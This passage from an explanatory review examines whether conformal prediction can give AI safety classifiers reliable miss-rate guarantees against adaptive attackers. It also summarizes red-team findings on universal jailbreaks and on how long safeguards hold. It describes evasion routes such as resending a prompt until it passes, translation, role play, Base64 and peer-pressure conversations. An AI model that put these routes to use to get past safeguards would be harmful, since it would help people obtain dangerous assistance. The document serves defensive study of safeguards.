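where α is the promised miss rate and n is the number of harmful cases in that group that the safeguard judged with a threshold in that range. The rule with a cycle of 20 uses only two thresholds. One has a miss rate of 0% and the other a miss rate of 100%, so it fails for both.

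The method, called MVP, works like this:

1. For each combination of group and threshold range, keep a tally of how far the catches so far are above or below the target.
2. When a new case arrives, combine the tallies for all the groups it belongs to.
3. If every range has caught too few cases, use the strictest threshold. If every range has caught too many, use the most lenient.
4. Otherwise, find two neighboring ranges, one with too many catches and one with too few. Pick at random between two thresholds that lie just on either side of the boundary between them.

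The two thresholds in the last step are so close that they nearly always lead to the same verdict. The random choice between them mostly determines which tally the case counts towards, and the method sets the odds so that the expected effects on the two tallies cancel out. The attacker may know the scoring method and everything that has happened so far, but must choose the next case before the method picks its threshold. With split conformal prediction, the attacker chooses the case after the threshold is set.

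Bastani and colleagues found that MVP tracked the scores in the sorted stock data and produced intervals of a sensible width. In another test, they added different disturbances to the returns in 20 overlapping groups of trading days. MVP had the right coverage in every group, but Gibbs and Candès' method did not.

MVP's main drawback for safeguards is that it needs the correct label for each case before it handles the next one. To control the miss rate, a developer would therefore have to identify every harmful request, including those that got through. If reviewers take two weeks to find a miss, the tallies are two weeks out of date, and an attacker can reuse a successful prompt in the meantime.

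A second difficulty is that the proof requires an attacker's scores not to pile up at a single value, as they do when someone keeps sending the same prompt. Bastani and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the scores, which makes the condition hold. But with a 5% target, the method would then settle into letting the repeated prompt through about one time in 20, so an attacker could keep sending it until it gets through.

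The theorem's bound is also loose. With ten threshold ranges and only one group, it still allows an average error of more than ten percentage points after a million cases in one range, which is too large to support a 5% guarantee. Errors in the experiments were far smaller, but an experiment on stock returns doesn't show how the method would perform against an attacker.

The developer also has to name the groups. The list could include coded prompts, prompts in Welsh and close copies of a known miss all at once, but an attacker can still look for a weakness that doesn't match any group on it.

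### Changes of limited size

Other methods limit what the attacker can do to each input. The usual example is a photograph in which the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces this work to a 2022 paper by Gendler and colleagues, which showed that such changes can break an ordinary conformal guarantee.

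*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines a robust guarantee as one that holds for every altered input within a fixed distance of the original. The usual approach is to work out the worst score that any permitted change could produce. Suppose a safeguard blocks everything that scores at least 0.6, and no permitted change can move a score by more than 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 preserves the guarantee, because the unaltered attacks are still exchangeable with the calibration attacks, and any attack that scored at least 0.6 before the change still scores at least 0.5 after it. But the safeguard now also blocks all the harmless inputs that score between 0.5 and 0.6.

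The difficult step is proving how far a score can move. Earlier methods averaged the classifier's output over many random disturbances. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and Kuipers, 2024) instead uses software that proves limits on a neural network's output. The method works with several measures of the size of a change, and its coverage stayed above the target in all the paper's experiments. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) gets smaller prediction sets by covering most possible changes instead of all of them. That suits random noise better than attacks, since an attacker will look for the changes that the method leaves out.

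These methods could protect a safeguard that screens images, at least against small changes to an image. Text is much harder because there is no good measure of distance between two wordings. Translating a request into classical Chinese changes every character but keeps the meaning, while adding the word "not" can reverse it. If the guarantee covers only changes of a few words, it doesn't cover translation, role play or Base64. A distance large enough to include them would also include a huge number of harmless prompts, which the safeguard would then have to block.

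A developer could instead measure distance between embeddings, but would then need to show that every rewording an attacker might think of stays close to the original. No conformal theorem can establish this. Angell and colleagues found that even rewordings with the same meaning can get very different results.

Robust methods allow for an attacker who disguises an ordinary request, but they assume that the original request is exchangeable with the calibration cases. An attacker can violate that assumption by writing a new request that resembles nothing in the calibration set.

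### A guarantee under peer pressure

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how much an attacker can reduce coverage without changing the question. Their experiments used multiple-choice questions, not safeguards. A language model gives each of four answers a probability, and conformal prediction keeps every answer whose probability is above a threshold, set so that the answers it keeps should include the right one 90% of the time.

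The threshold was calibrated while four openly available models answered alone. Coverage fell from 90% to 73.9% when each model received the same kind of question along with an invented conversation in which other AI models all gave the same wrong answer. When the invented models disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer, coverage rose slightly above 90%.

Hu and Su also combined the four models into one system and looked at the questions on which it was least sure but still usually included the right answer. An attacker would do best to target these. The system answers on its own if only one answer remains in the set and otherwise asks a person:

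| | No pressure | Pressure, calibrated without it | Pressure, calibrated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, all questions | 90.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Coverage, targeted questions | 87.3% | 47.4% | 83.9% |
| Questions answered without a person | 44.6% | 9.2% | 3.6% |

Calibrating under the same pressure restored the guarantee, as the theory predicts, because the test cases were again exchangeable with the calibration cases. The models were just as easy to mislead as before, but the system met the guarantee by keeping more answers, an average of 3.1 of the four instead of 2.4, and it passed nearly every question to a person.

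Recalibration also depends on knowing what the pressure will look like, because an attacker can write a different conversation afterwards. Weighting the calibration cases, as a developer would for a change in traffic, has no effect because the questions do not change. Hu and Su consider treating the invented conversation as part of the input, but the weights would then need the distribution of such conversations to be stable, and the attacker can change it at will.

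The attacker doesn't need to know the right answers. In one test, Hu and Su attacked only the 10% of questions on which the system's reported confidence was lowest. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but a developer who monitored only overall coverage would have seen a drop from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Some of the damage was predictable before the attack. Across six models, those that abandoned their answers more often under pressure tended to keep less coverage, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 in two datasets. Confidence and accuracy without pressure were poor predictors. But six models is a small sample, and the typical correlation was only −0.49 when Hu and Su measured the rate of abandoned answers on one type of task and coverage on another.

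Something similar probably happens with a safeguard that reads a whole conversation or the web pages an agent has visited, since an attacker can write much of that text. The same harmful request may score differently depending on the text around it. But this study did not test that, and a safety classifier may be harder or easier to sway than a model answering exam questions.

### How long safeguards have held in official tests

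If attackers adapt, the effort they need to find a reliable attack is more informative than an average miss rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes some figures on this effort. In two years of tests, the institute's staff acted as attackers and found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tested.

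The time needed to get past safeguards differed widely between two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get reliable answers to requests about biological misuse from the earlier system, using an attack that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

Each of those times comes from a single search, so it is a poor guide to how long the next search would take. If an expert had the same chance of success in every hour, one success after seven hours would be consistent with an average search time of about 2 to 280 hours (a 95% interval). The attacks also worked reliably once the testers had found them, so the seven hours measure only the time to the safeguard's first failure, not the time between later failures.

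The institute's results suggest where safeguards are likely to fail. Safeguards were usually much stronger against biological misuse than against other kinds, and some recent systems failed against basic, widely available attacks. Models that anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

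Developers have begun to report results against adaptive attackers too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attackers adjust their approach to the model's answers over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This is a much better measure for persistent attackers than an average. In a separate set of tests on cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would still succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different and should be measured directly. OpenAI also ran the system card's jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in its products, so the results don't show how long the full system would withstand attack.

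Independent testers found large differences between companies' safeguards in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. But holding in one test does not show that a model is secure. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's documentation by the security company Penligent, the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release, some within hours.
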